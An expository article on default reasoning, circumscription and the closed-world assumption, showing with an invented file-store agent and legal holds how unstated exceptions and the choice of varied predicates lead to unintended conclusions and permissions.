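# Unintended conclusions from default and exception rules in an AI agent's rule base

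## Rules with exceptions and what counts as an unintended conclusion

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as deleting files or booking travel. One way to direct an agent is to give it a rule base, a set of rules and facts from which it derives what is true and what it may do. Most of the rules that people write for agents are default rules, which apply in the normal case but give way to exceptions that the rule writer lists separately. To use a default rule, the agent has to assume, usually without proof, that the case in front of it is not an exception. This assumption has consequences, some of which are statements that nobody wrote down or would have agreed to.

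Logicians and computer scientists have studied this kind of reasoning since the 1970s and have built several formal systems for it. In circumscription, the agent considers only situations with as few exceptions as the facts allow. In default logic, it applies default rules as long as they stay consistent with everything else it believes. In answer set programming, it treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it. The systems differ, sometimes significantly, but all let an agent act on a rule without first ruling out each exception.

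### Why rule writers leave exceptions open

Writing every exception into a rule is impractical, as John McCarthy explained in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. Anyone can think of further conditions, and a rule that included even the ones people have thought of would be almost impossible to apply, because the agent would have to check each one before using the boat. This is the qualification problem. McCarthy proposed a rule that the boat can be used to cross unless something prevents it. If the agent can't infer from the available facts that something prevents it, the agent concludes that nothing does.

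Taken literally, the open-ended rule has almost no content, since it amounts to "the boat can be used unless it can't". McCarthy granted this, but he thought the rule was useful because it suggests a plan that the agent can then follow.

Even a complete list of exceptions would leave a second difficulty. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) uses the example of the rule that professors teach, to which department chairs are an exception. To apply the rule to Professor Jones, a strict reasoner would need proof that none of the listed exceptions applies to her, but usually all anyone knows about her is that she is a professor. People apply the rule anyway, and take the conclusion back if she turns out to be a chair.

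### Conclusions that a new fact can remove

Taking a conclusion back is exactly what ordinary mathematical logic does not allow. That logic is monotonic: whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows after someone adds more sentences. A proof rests on premises, and the premises are all still there after the addition. In nonmonotonic reasoning, by contrast, a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. The stock example has two lines:

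- Tweety is a bird, and birds normally fly. Conclusion: Tweety flies.
- Tweety is a bird, birds normally fly, and Tweety is a penguin. The conclusion is gone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that deduction has a clear standard of success, that true premises lead to true conclusions, and that reasoning with defaults gives up this standard. Conclusions drawn from defaults hold only plausibly or typically, so an agent can start from true sentences, reason without error, and still reach a false conclusion.

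The notion of a model helps explain how a false conclusion can arise. A model is an assignment of objects and truth values that makes every sentence of the rule base true. Loosely, it is one way the world could be, given the rule base. In ordinary logic, a statement follows from the rule base if it is true in every model. An agent that uses defaults sets aside some models as too abnormal and accepts what is true in all the rest.

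### Abnormality and the closed world

Rule writers usually mark exceptions with an abnormality predicate, written *ab*, which is true of a case to which a given default rule does not apply. "Birds normally fly" becomes "a bird that is not *ab* flies", and a further rule makes penguins *ab*. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, used this as the general pattern for default rules and had the agent keep *ab* true of as little as possible. He pointed out that an axiom making ostriches abnormal only stops the agent from using the rule about birds to infer that ostriches can fly, and does not imply that they cannot.

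The closed-world assumption extends the same habit to every statement, whether or not it concerns exceptions, so the agent treats whatever it does not know to be true as false. Reiter (1977) described the assumption for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases*. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, and a clerk who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that it does not fly there. The assumption avoids having to store a large number of negative facts. In Reiter's small example, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairings, of which four hold. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the other eight as explicit negatives before the database could answer the question "Who does not teach student B?", and in a real database the negatives would far outnumber everything else.

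Reiter specified that the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain. If nobody knows whether a certain teacher has a certain student, leaving the pair out of the table amounts to denying that the teacher has that student. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, make the same point about an electrical system in which users report only the switches that are up. The agent may infer that an unreported switch is down only if the user left it out because it is down, not because its position is unknown, and nothing in the database shows which reason applies.

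### A file store

A small invented case, offered purely as an illustration, shows the mechanism at work. An agent clears out a company's file store. Some files may be under legal hold, meaning that the company must preserve them because of a lawsuit or an investigation. The rule base contains the following:

- Deletion rule: the agent may delete a temporary file that is not abnormal. In symbols, temporary(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → may_delete(x).
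- Hold rule: a file under legal hold is abnormal. In symbols, hold(x) → ab(x).
- Facts: f1 and f2 are temporary files, and they are distinct.

For f1 alone, there are eight combinations of yes-or-no answers to whether it is under hold, whether it is abnormal, and whether the agent may delete it. Three break a rule, which leaves five.

| f1 is under legal hold | f1 is abnormal | The agent may delete f1 |
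|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

f2 has the same five possibilities, so the rule base has 25 models if f1 and f2 are the only files. In ten of them the agent is not allowed to delete f1. Ordinary logic therefore can't prove that the agent is allowed to delete f1, and the same is true of f2. An agent that waited for proof would never delete either one.

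Now let the agent assume that no file is abnormal unless the facts force it to be. Only the top row of the table survives. In that row the agent may delete the file, which is what the designers were after. But in that row the file is also not under legal hold. The designers entered nothing at all about which files are under hold, and the agent now has an opinion on the matter. (Whether it really gets this far depends on the logic and on its settings, in particular on which predicates the agent may reinterpret in order to keep abnormality small.)

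If someone then adds the fact that f1 is under hold, the three upper rows drop out. The deletion rule no longer applies to f1, though it still applies to f2. Two rows remain for f1, and in one of them the agent may delete it. McCarthy's point about ostriches applies here too, because the hold rule removes a permission without adding a prohibition. A further convention protects f1, which is that the agent deletes only files it has derived a permission to delete.

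### What makes a conclusion unintended

An unintended conclusion is one that follows from the rule base under its semantics (the logic's definition of what follows from what) but that the designers neither stated nor meant. The designers never stated that the agent may delete f2, but they meant it, because the deletion rule is for producing such permissions. If asked whether f1 is under legal hold, they would have said they did not know, so the agent's "no" is unintended even if it is true.

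In *5.1 Propositions*, Poole and Mackworth describe a designer who has a particular world in mind, the intended interpretation, and writes sentences that are true in it. The computer has no access to that world and works only from the sentences. In ordinary logic this does not lead to false conclusions, because the intended world is one of the models of the sentences, and whatever holds in every model holds there too. An agent with defaults rules out some of the models. The intended world can be among them, and the agent's conclusions can then be false in it.

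Suppose f1 is under hold but nobody has entered this, and the agent concludes that it may delete f1. *5.5 Knowledge-Level Debugging*, by Poole and Mackworth, describes a reliable way to find the source of a false answer when the rules have no defaults. One starts from the false answer, finds the rule that produced it, asks a person whether each of the rule's conditions is true, and traces any false condition back to its own source. The search must end at a false sentence in the rule base, because a sound procedure cannot reach a false answer without using one. In the case of f1, the deletion rule is as the designers want it, and the file is temporary. The remaining condition, that f1 is not abnormal, is false, but no sentence in the rule base asserts it. The agent assumed it because nothing in the rule base showed that f1 was abnormal, so the search ends without finding a sentence to correct.

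In a rule base without defaults, a missing sentence can only prevent the agent from drawing a conclusion, but with defaults it can also let the agent draw one that the sentence would have blocked. This failure differs from one caused by a wrong fact, such as a label that marks a signed contract as a temporary file. It also differs from a programming error, in which the software derives something the logic does not support, and from a rule violation, such as deleting a file without having derived permission. In the file store, the agent reasons correctly by its own semantics and does what the result allows.

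Whether a conclusion is unintended also depends on what people have agreed silence means. McCarthy's example in the *Applications* paper is a customer who orders a bird cage. If the builder leaves the top off, the customer need not pay, even though nobody told the builder that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so. This is a convention about communication, and McCarthy notes that it would hold even if most of the birds people talk about could not fly. In the file store, if the legal department has agreed to enter every hold before the agent runs, the designers meant the agent to conclude that "f1 is not under hold". Without that agreement, the same conclusion, derived in the same way from the same rules, is a guess. McCarthy had made a similar distinction in 1980, when he wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles and a rule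 of conjecture in life.

### Unwanted beliefs, unwanted permissions and lost conclusions

Unintended conclusions do different kinds of damage, and the mildest is an unwanted belief. The conclusion "Neither f1 nor f2 is under legal hold" harms nobody until the agent passes it on. If a lawyer asks whether the file store holds anything relevant to a case, for instance, the agent answers "no" when the accurate answer is "none on record".

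An unwanted permission is more serious, because the agent acts on it. Suppose the order to preserve f1 arrived this morning and is still in somebody's inbox. The agent derives permission to delete f1 and deletes it. When a clerk enters the hold in the afternoon, the agent withdraws the permission, as nonmonotonic reasoning requires, but the file is already gone. Withdrawing a conclusion helps only if nobody has already done something irreversible because of it. McCarthy noted that a program that has made a plan by circumscription might carry it out immediately or, more cautiously, first look for facts that would change the plan.

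The remaining kind is the loss of a conclusion that the designer expected. Some losses are intended, such as losing the permission to delete f1 once it is under hold. Others surprise the designer. Suppose the file store also has a rule that the agent scans every temporary file that is not abnormal for viruses. Recording the hold on f1 makes the file abnormal, which removes both the permission to delete it and the conclusion that the agent scans it. The designer did not intend the hold to exempt the file from scanning. The conclusion was lost because the designer added a true fact, not because one was missing, and this cannot happen in monotonic logic.

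McCarthy introduced *ab* with this problem in mind. He observed that every object is abnormal in some way, and that a bird that is abnormal in its ability to fly should not therefore count as abnormal in everything else. He therefore attached abnormality to aspects of an object, so that f1 could be abnormal as regards deletion and normal as regards scanning. A rule base with one default rule, like the original file store, can do without aspects. With several defaults, the writer has to decide which of them share an aspect. If a hold should block two rules but is written with the aspect of only one, the other stays in force. Aspects are also abstract entities, and McCarthy called their unintuitiveness "somewhat a blemish on the theory".

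## How circumscription selects minimal models

In the file store, the agent concluded that f1 was not under legal hold because it considered only models with no avoidable abnormal cases. Circumscription calls these minimal models. A model is minimal if no other model of the same rules and facts has a proper subset of its abnormal cases. The agent concludes whatever is true in all the minimal models.

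How small the set of abnormal cases can get depends on what else the agent may change to shrink it. Someone has to decide what the agent may change, and in the file store that decision determines whether the agent draws any conclusion about legal holds.

### The formula

McCarthy gave a first version of circumscription in 1980 and a more general one in the *Applications* paper, which appeared in a journal in 1986. In slightly modernised notation, the later formula is:

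A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [ ( A(P′) ∧ ∀x (E(P′, x) → E(P, x)) ) → ∀x (E(P′, x) ↔ E(P, x)) ]

Here A is the whole rule base, joined into one long sentence. P is the list of predicates that the agent may reinterpret, and P′ is an alternative reading of the same list. E is the condition that the agent keeps as rare as possible, which for default rules is just ab(x). The clauses, from left to right, amount to this:

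- A(P): the rule base is true under the reading P.
- ∀P′: take any reading P′ of the same predicates.
- A(P′): suppose that the rule base is true under P′ as well.
- ∀x (E(P′, x) → E(P, x)): suppose also that whatever is abnormal under P′ is abnormal under P, so that P′ adds no abnormal cases.
- ∀x (E(P′, x) ↔ E(P, x)): then exactly the same things are abnormal under both, so P′ has not removed any cases either.

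A model is minimal if no reinterpretation keeps every rule true and removes an abnormal case without creating a new one. One model is smaller than another only if its set of abnormal cases is a proper subset of the other's, so having fewer abnormal cases is not enough. For example, a model in which only f1 is abnormal is not smaller than one in which only f2 and f3 are, since neither set contains the other.

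The formula is second-order because "any reading P′" ranges over predicates, rather than only over objects as in first-order logic. This makes it hard to use in general. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988) point out in *Compiling Circumscriptive Theories into Logic Programs* that no general algorithm can decide whether a statement follows by circumscription. Often, though, the formula reduces to a first-order sentence. McCarthy called such circumscriptions collapsible. This reduction is always possible when every predicate takes a single argument and there are no functions, as in the file store.

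We can find the simpler sentence by guessing a good P′ and substituting it. If the agent may reinterpret *ab* and *may_delete* but not *hold*, a good guess is that the abnormal files are exactly those under hold, and that the agent may delete all the others. Both rules are true under this guess. It also adds no abnormal cases, because the hold rule already makes every file under hold abnormal. So the last clause applies, and the abnormal files are exactly those under hold. The deletion rule then becomes "the agent may delete a temporary file that is not under hold".

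If the agent can reinterpret *hold* too, it can guess that no file is abnormal, that no file is under hold, and that the agent may delete everything. The facts and both rules are true again under this guess (the hold rule trivially, since there are no holds). An empty set of abnormal files can't add any, so the last clause gives the conclusion that no file is abnormal. Since a hold would make a file abnormal, it follows that no file is under hold.

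The argument for two files also applies to a store of a million, provided that no fact in the rule base places any of them under hold.

### Minimised, varied and fixed predicates

The two derivations differ only in the role of *hold*. McCarthy compared the roles to those in a minimisation problem in calculus, where one quantity is to be as small as possible, some quantities are variables that one chooses so as to reach the minimum, and others are parameters that stay as given. A predicate can likewise have one of three roles:

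- The agent makes a minimised predicate true of as little as possible. For default rules this is *ab*.
- It may give a varied predicate whatever values help to make *ab* smaller.
- It leaves a fixed predicate alone. It compares two models only if they agree on every fixed predicate, so it can never get rid of an abnormal case by changing one.

(In the formula, *ab* itself belongs to the list P along with the varied predicates, since otherwise there would be nothing to minimise.)

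When the predicate *hold* is fixed, the agent considers each possible arrangement of holds in turn and minimises abnormality within it. The agent still does not know which files are under hold, because fixing a predicate does not specify its values.

McCarthy complained that some of the literature wrongly assumed that nonmonotonic reasoning makes every predicate as small as possible. The resulting theorems about what such reasoning cannot do were, in his view, irrelevant to AI and databases because their premises were too narrow.

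The opposite error is to fix too many predicates. If *may_delete* is fixed as well as *hold*, circumscription doesn't let the agent in the file store derive permission to delete anything. In a model where f1 is not under hold and the agent may not delete it, the deletion rule requires f1 to be abnormal. Removing that abnormality would mean changing *may_delete*, which is fixed, so the model counts as minimal. McCarthy varies *flies* in his bird example for the same reason, since the axioms are meant to determine what flies.

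### Counting the models of the file store

Suppose again that f1 and f2 are the only files, and keep *temporary* fixed throughout. The rule base had 25 models before any minimisation.

With both *may_delete* and *hold* varied, one minimal model remains. Neither file is under hold, neither is abnormal, and the agent may delete both.

With *may_delete* varied and *hold* fixed, each file has three possibilities:

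- It is not under hold, it is normal, and the agent may delete it.
- It is under hold and abnormal, and the agent may delete it.
- It is under hold and abnormal, and the agent may not delete it.

The two files are independent, so there are nine minimal models. The only conclusion about holds and permissions that is true in all nine is that each file is under hold, deletable, or both. An agent that deletes a file only if it has derived permission to do so will therefore leave both files alone until someone tells it about the holds.

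There are nine minimal models but only four ways to place holds on two files, because a hold on a file leaves open whether deleting it is permitted. If neither file is under hold, there is one minimal model. If only f1 is under hold, there are two, and likewise for f2. If both are under hold, there are four, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9.

### Cancelling a rule and prohibiting an act

The rules leave open whether the agent may delete a held file, because the hold rule cancels the deletion rule for that file but doesn't prohibit deletion. To forbid it, the designers need a strict rule, meaning one without exceptions, that the agent may not delete a file under hold, written hold(x) → ¬may_delete(x). This rules out models in which a file is held and may still be deleted. In the minimal models, each of the two files is now either not held and deletable or held and not deletable, which leaves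 four minimal models, one for each arrangement of holds.

| Predicates that vary along with *ab* | Minimal models | What the agent concludes about f1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | nothing about holds or permission |
| *may_delete* | 9 | f1 is under hold, or the agent may delete it |
| *may_delete*, with the strict rule added | 4 | f1 is under hold, or the agent may delete it, but not both |
| *may_delete* and *hold* | 1 | f1 is not under hold, and the agent may delete it |

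Gelfond and Lifschitz worked through the same contrast with a bird called Opus. In their first version, birds normally fly, Opus is a bird, and Opus is abnormal is given as a fact. The agent can then neither prove nor refute that Opus flies. In the second version, Opus is a penguin, all penguins are birds, and under a strict rule no penguin flies. The agent now concludes that Opus does not fly. It also concludes, without being told, that Opus is abnormal, because otherwise the rule about birds would make Opus fly. For the same reason, the strict rule in the file store makes the hold rule redundant for temporary files, since any temporary file the agent may not delete has to be abnormal.

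McCarthy's ostrich example also needs a second axiom, because an ostrich's abnormality leaves open whether it flies. Under this axiom, an ostrich doesn't fly unless it is abnormal in some further way. The axiom is a default rule, so it allows for an ostrich that does fly. That seems right for ostriches but would be a mistake for legal holds, because each further default adds an assumption for the agent to make and a strict rule does not.

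*Notes for circum* (1983), a file of McCarthy's working notes for the paper, offers designers a test. The bird axioms have no single minimal model, because different models contain different kinds of birds. But once one settles which things are birds, ostriches and so on, circumscription determines *ab* and *flies* completely, and the notes make this kind of uniqueness a goal when writing axioms. The original file store fails the test because settling the holds determines *ab* but leaves *may_delete* open. The version with the strict rule passes.

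However, the strict rule does not change the result for an agent that may vary *hold*. That agent still selects the single model in which there are no holds, and in that model a rule about files under hold has no files to apply to.

### Aspects

McCarthy's aspects keep a hold on f1 from also cancelling its virus scan. Formally, an aspect is a function that takes a file and returns an abstract object, such as "f1 as regards deletion". The rules become:

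- temporary(x) ∧ ¬ab(deletion(x)) → may_delete(x)
- temporary(x) ∧ ¬ab(scanning(x)) → scans(x)
- hold(x) → ab(deletion(x))

A hold on f1 now forces ab(deletion(f1)) to be true. Nothing forces ab(scanning(f1)), so if *scans* can vary, the agent scans f1 in every minimal model.

This also requires axioms that keep the aspects distinct, which are easy to forget. Without them, deletion(f1) and scanning(f1) could be two names for one object, and in a model where they are, the hold also stops the scan. In an example with three aspects, McCarthy used six such axioms: three stating that no two aspects ever coincide, and three stating that different objects have different aspects. He remarked that the list would get rather long with more aspects.

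The same problem arises with the files, so the rule base includes the fact that f1 and f2 are distinct. Gelfond and Lifschitz note that logic programming assumes different names stand for different things, whereas circumscription does not. Without the extra fact, a hold on f1 would remove the agent's permission to delete f2, because f1 and f2 might be the same file.

An aspect can depend on more than one thing. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) gave an axiom under which an object stays where it is unless the combination of object, event and situation is abnormal in a certain aspect. He valued this form because it lets people add conditions later without rewriting the original rule. If the company discovers a new reason for keeping files, such as a tax audit, the designers add one rule ending in ab(deletion(x)) and leave the deletion rule unchanged.

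### The bird axioms

The *Applications* paper has a larger example, in which the choice of varied predicates gives stranger results. Leaving out a rule about feathers, the axioms are:

- A thing that is not abnormal in aspect 1 does not fly.
- Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
- A bird that is not abnormal in aspect 2 flies.
- Ostriches and penguins are abnormal in aspect 2.
- An ostrich that is not abnormal in aspect 3 does not fly, and nor does a penguin that is not abnormal in aspect 4.
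- Ostriches and penguins are birds.
- A canary that is not abnormal in aspect 5 is a bird.

(The last axiom has an exception in case somebody uses "canary" as in a 1930s gangster film.)

McCarthy's intended setting varies *flies* and fixes the kinds of animal. He worked this out for a shorter set of axioms, with ostriches as the only exceptional birds, using the same guess-and-substitute method as above. He guessed that the fliers are exactly the birds that aren't ostriches, which he described as "wishful thinking", and that the only abnormalities are birds in aspect 1 and ostriches in aspect 2. EKL, an interactive theorem prover, accepted a 21-step proof that the guess about the fliers was right. EKL could not perform circumscription itself, so McCarthy entered the circumscription formula as an assumption. The final conclusion still depends on that assumption, which he thought appropriate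 for a rule of conjecture. He also reported finding bugs in his axioms while getting EKL to accept the proof.

Then he asked what would happen if *bird* could vary too. The agent would conclude that the only birds are penguins, canaries and ostriches. By the second axiom, every bird is an exception to the rule that things don't fly, so every bird adds one abnormality. The agent avoids that abnormality by concluding that a thing isn't a bird wherever the axioms allow it. They allow it for a robin, but they require ostriches and penguins to be birds, and denying that a canary is a bird adds an abnormality in aspect 5 instead.

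If the agent may also vary *penguin*, *ostrich* and *canary*, it can make *ab* false of everything by having no birds at all. Every axiom remains true, and a designer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. The file store gave the same kind of result when *hold* varied, but designers might recognise *hold* as a list of exceptions. Here the agent removes all birds, including the ordinary ones that the default rule was written for, because the axioms treat being a bird as an exception to another rule.

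McCarthy added that naming particular birds fixes the problem. Given a canary called Tweety and an ostrich called Joe, the agent concludes that Tweety can fly and Joe cannot, even if everything varies. This is correct for Joe, but the conclusion about Tweety doesn't quite follow from the axioms as written, because of the gangster exception. Either Tweety is a bird, which makes it abnormal in aspect 1, or Tweety is a canary that isn't a bird, which makes it abnormal in aspect 5. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both kinds of model are minimal, and in the second kind Tweety doesn't fly. The notes for improvement at the end of McCarthy's draft include this tie and the remark that one would like to give some abnormalities priority over others.

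### The policy database

Much depends on which predicates vary, so an agent needs a source for that information. McCarthy rejected building it into the program as contrary to the declarative spirit, in which knowledge is in sentences that any program can use. He didn't think an ordinary sentence of the rule base would work either, because the instruction is nonmonotonic. He proposed a separate "policy" database of statements about how to use the rule base, though he called this "somewhat unsatisfactory". His example was a statement that the agent is to minimise *ab* while varying *ab*, *flies*, *bird*, *ostrich* and *penguin*.

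That example shows how easily a policy can produce unintended conclusions. *Canary* is not on the list, so it stays fixed. Applying the policy to the bird axioms without naming any particular birds implies that there are no ostriches or penguins, and that any birds that exist are canaries. McCarthy mentioned a different drawback: whoever adds a new kind of bird must also remember to update the list.

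McCarthy also tried to avoid choosing which predicates vary. In what he called the simple abnormality formalism, they all do, so no policy is necessary, but the axioms alone have to be strong enough to "tie them down". The file store example shows what happens when they aren't. McCarthy had hoped that this formalism would be adequate for common sense knowledge but concluded that it apparently was not. He changed his mind because of another canary example, in which the bird's ability to fly depended on a tie between two abnormalities.

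McCarthy's more modest suggestion in the same paper is to write the assumption as a separate default rule. For birds, the rule is an axiom that anything not abnormal in aspect 8 is not a bird. He thought this was more straightforward than relying on the side effects of varying *bird*, and less likely to cause trouble later. In the file store, the equivalent rule would be that a file is normally not under hold. An agent allowed to vary *hold* would still reach the same conclusion, but a lawyer reading the rule base could now see the assumption and object to it.

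Later work made the policy part of the formal theory. In *Circumscriptive Theories* (1987), Lifschitz observed that people usually described their policies informally or in special notation outside the rule base, and he proposed writing the policy as axioms alongside the others. Gelfond and Lifschitz define a circumscriptive theory as a pair, the axioms and the policy, so its conclusions depend on both. *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases* (2023) concerns a family of logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. There, the policy is a "circumscription pattern" that sorts every class name into minimised, fixed or varying. Anyone who adds a class to such a rule base must therefore give it a role, whereas in McCarthy's format a forgotten class is fixed without warning.

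In practice, the policy should count as part of the rule base's meaning because the sentences alone do not determine what the agent may do. Two companies could give their agents identical rules and facts about f1 and f2, but one might let *hold* vary while the other fixes it. The first company's agent would delete both files, and the second's would delete neither. A reviewer who saw only the rules could not tell which company had the problem. Changing the policy would also change an agent's permissions without any edit to the rules.

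Software limitations can influence whether designers minimise a predicate or fix it. In their first example about Opus, Gelfond and Lifschitz minimise *bird* as well as *ab*, so the agent concludes that Joe, a third individual whom the facts never describe, is not a bird. They say in a footnote that it would be equally reasonable to fix *bird*, which would leave open whether Joe is a bird. However, their method of translating circumscription into logic programs cannot handle fixed predicates.

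According to *Adding Circumscription to Decidable Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2024), circumscribed description logics stay decidable (an algorithm can always settle what follows) because designers may minimise or fix only one-place predicates and must let relations between two things vary. If a company represents holds as a relation between a file and a lawsuit, its designers cannot fix that relation, but they can define a one-place predicate for "under hold in some lawsuit" and fix that. The agent then cannot reduce abnormality by changing which files are under hold.

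## Conclusions that exceptions do not exist

Near the end of the *Applications* paper, McCarthy listed what his formalism still lacked. He admitted there that some circumscriptions have "unwanted conclusions", for instance that there are no ostriches if nobody has mentioned any. The conclusion that no file is under legal hold is similar. In both cases, the designers describe a class of exceptions, the facts don't identify any members, and the agent infers that the class is empty.

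### From one bird to no penguins

Etherington, Kraus and Perlis (1990), in *Nonmonotonicity and the Scope of Reasoning*, reduced the problem to three sentences:

- Penguins are birds that do not fly. In symbols, penguin(x) → bird(x) ∧ ¬flies(x).
- A bird that is not abnormal flies. In symbols, bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x).
- Tweety is a bird.

The agent minimises *ab* and may vary the other predicates. Nobody has written that penguins are abnormal, but this follows from the rules, as it did for the penguin Opus. Each penguin therefore adds an abnormality.

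All three sentences are true in a reading where nothing is a penguin, nothing is abnormal and every bird flies. The set of abnormal things can therefore be empty, so it is empty in every minimal model. In those models Tweety flies, as the designer wanted. Since penguins don't fly, Tweety is not a penguin. And since any penguin would be abnormal, there are no penguins.

A designer might accept the conclusion that Tweety is not a penguin, because she could not fly if she were one. But the conclusion that there are no penguins also covers birds that nobody asked about and that the agent has never heard of. Etherington and colleagues call this kind of inference "both reasonable and nonsensical". Default reasoning does involve assuming that things are as normal as possible, but whether Tweety is a typical bird should not depend on whether an atypical one exists somewhere else.

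### Fixing the exception

An obvious repair is to hold *penguin* fixed during minimization. The abnormal things in each minimal model are then exactly the penguins, however many there are, so the agent no longer concludes that there are no penguins. But Tweety is a penguin in some of these models, so the agent can conclude only that she flies unless she is a penguin. Etherington and colleagues found this unsatisfactory.

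If the exception is held fixed, the agent concludes that penguins are the only birds that don't fly, which the three sentences alone do not imply. This rules out exceptions that nobody listed, which were McCarthy's worry about the rowboat. But the agent still needs proof that each listed exception does not apply, like the strict reasoner who could not apply the rule about teaching to Professor Jones.

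The file store's rules have the same form as the penguin sentences once the designers add the strict rule that the agent may not delete a file under hold. As the count of minimal models showed, the agent deletes neither file when *hold* is fixed. For the agent to delete f1, the designers have to enter "f1 is not under hold", and they have to enter a similar fact for every other file they want deleted. If three files in a store of a million are under hold and the designers want the rest deleted, they have to enter 999,997 negative facts. The closed-world assumption is meant to make such entries unnecessary.

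### Asserting that an exception exists

The other repair is to add the sentence "there is a penguin", which contradicts the unwanted conclusion. The agent can then no longer conclude that there are no penguins, but it also stops concluding that Tweety flies.

If a penguin exists, at least one thing must be abnormal, and one is enough. The penguin is Tweety in some minimal models and another bird in others. Both kinds of model are minimal because neither's set of abnormal things contains the other's. Tweety flies only in the models where the penguin is another bird.

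A counterexample axiom asserts that a default has an exception without identifying it. "There is a penguin" is one, because it implies that some bird does not fly. Perlis (1986), in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, proved that if c has property P and something with P lacks property Q, minimising the things that lack Q never yields the conclusion that c has Q, even if the agent may vary both properties. The proof uses a minimal model in which c is the only thing with P that lacks Q.

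This is awkward because anyone who uses a default already believes the counterexample axiom. If all birds flew, a strict rule would be enough. So a designer who merely tells the agent that its rule has exceptions stops it from using the rule.

Poole (1989) gives a legal example in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*. People are innocent by default, but somebody is guilty of the crime. The agent then can't conclude that any particular person is innocent. Poole finds it awkward that the agent doesn't conclude that Judge Jones is innocent, but does conclude that either he or Jack the Ripper is innocent.

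Naming the exception doesn't help by itself. If the designer adds that Opus is a bird that does not fly, Tweety might still be Opus, because circumscription does not assume that different names refer to different things. Adding that Tweety is not Opus restores the conclusion that Tweety flies, but Perlis objects that this begs the question, since the designer has assumed in advance that Tweety is not the exception. The designer presumably also believes that there are flightless birds besides Opus, and adding this removes the conclusion again.

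The counterexample axiom also leads the agent to conclude that exactly one bird in the world does not fly, because one flightless bird is enough to make the axiom true and every minimal model therefore contains exactly one. This is not much better than concluding that there are no penguins, which the axiom was meant to prevent. Perlis remarks that the existence of a flightless bird suggests "few" rather than "only one", and would prefer an agent that did not commit to a number.

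Suppose a lawyer warns the designers that some file in the store is under hold, without knowing which, and they add this to the rule base with *hold* varied. If f1 and f2 are the only files, two minimal models remain. In one, f1 is under hold and the agent may delete f2, and in the other, f2 is under hold and the agent may delete f1. Neither permission is true in both models, so the agent can't derive permission to delete either file. This is probably what the lawyer wants, although the same kind of axiom was a nuisance in the Tweety example.

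It is a poor safeguard, though, because in a store of a million files, one unidentified hold produces a million minimal models and stops every deletion. Circumscription works the same way however many candidates there are, but Perlis thought that the number should matter. A detective with ten suspects is right to be wary of each, but with a thousand suspects this becomes counterproductive.

A worse defect is that recording a hold on one file can remove the warning's protection from the other files. If a clerk records a hold on f3, which the rule base lists as distinct from the rest, that hold is enough to make the lawyer's warning true. The agent then concludes that f3 is the only file under hold and derives permission to delete all the others. If the lawyer's warning was about f1, the clerk has removed f1's only protection by entering a true fact about a different file.

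McCarthy tentatively suggested bringing in the notion of the present situation. He thought an axiom that ostriches exist would do no harm if the agent could vary only which ostriches are present. The agent could then conclude that there are no ostriches here while accepting that they exist elsewhere. In the file store, the agent would accept that the company has files under hold but conclude that none of them are in this store. This removes the absurd general claim and keeps the permissions, but the harmful conclusion remains, because the files in this store are the ones the agent can delete.

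### What using a default commits the agent to

Poole asked whether an agent that uses a default should also conclude that the exceptions to it are absent. In his example, the agent knows only that Polly is a bird, and emus are the exception to the rule that birds fly. He found three answers in existing systems.

An agent can conclude only that Polly flies or is an emu. The rationale is that it doesn't know whether she is an emu, so it doesn't know whether she flies, and it should not use a rule about flying to infer her species. Circumscription gives this answer when *emu* is fixed. Poole replies that this is just "a new syntax for disjunctions", not default reasoning. The rule "birds fly, but emus are exceptions" becomes "every bird is an emu or flies". With a realistic list of exceptions, before concluding that Polly flies, the agent would have to prove that she is not an emu, not a roast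 duck, not still in the shell, and so on.

Poole's objection assumes that people use defaults to predict what is true, as he says at the start of the paper. An agent that can't predict whether Polly flies is useless for that purpose. But the deletion rule permits an act that nobody can undo, while an agent that wrongly leaves a file alone only wastes some disk space. The disjunction is a less bad answer for that rule, though a company would still have little reason to buy an agent that never deletes anything.

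Alternatively, the agent can conclude that Polly flies without concluding anything about whether she is an emu. Default logic allows this with what Reiter called semi-normal defaults. The agent checks that "Polly flies and is not an emu" is consistent with its beliefs, but then adds only "Polly flies". In the file store, it could derive permission to delete f1 and still answer "I don't know" when a lawyer asks whether f1 is under hold. The designers get the permission without the unwanted belief, but only if the rule base lacks the strict rule that the agent may not delete files under hold. With that rule, "the agent may delete f1" implies, by ordinary logic, that f1 is not under hold.

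An agent that doesn't record the assumptions behind its defaults still relies on them, but it can't compare them with each other. *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief* (Poole, 1990) gives an example with two defaults. A bird flies if it is consistent to suppose that it flies and is not dead, and a member of an ancient species is fossilised if it is consistent to suppose that it is fossilised and dead. If Fred is a bird of an ancient species, the agent concludes both that he flies, supposing he is not dead, and that he is fossilised, supposing he is dead. The same problem arises when the agent knows that one of two exceptions holds but not which.

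Poole grants that it is sometimes right to apply a default to each case separately, even when its assumptions cannot all be true together. For example, a default might say that someone who has a motive and may be guilty is a suspect. Pete and Mary both have motives, and the detective knows that one of them is not guilty, but not which one. It is reasonable to go on treating both as suspects, because being a suspect depends on what the detective knows. Poole thought such cases were unusual.

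Whether an agent's permission to delete a file assumes that no hold exists depends on the company's policy. If the policy allows the agent to delete any temporary file with no hold on record, the permission depends on the record, and the agent doesn't need to assume anything about actual holds. If the policy protects every file under hold, recorded or not, an agent that finds no hold on record and concludes that it may delete the file is making an unstated assumption that there is no hold.

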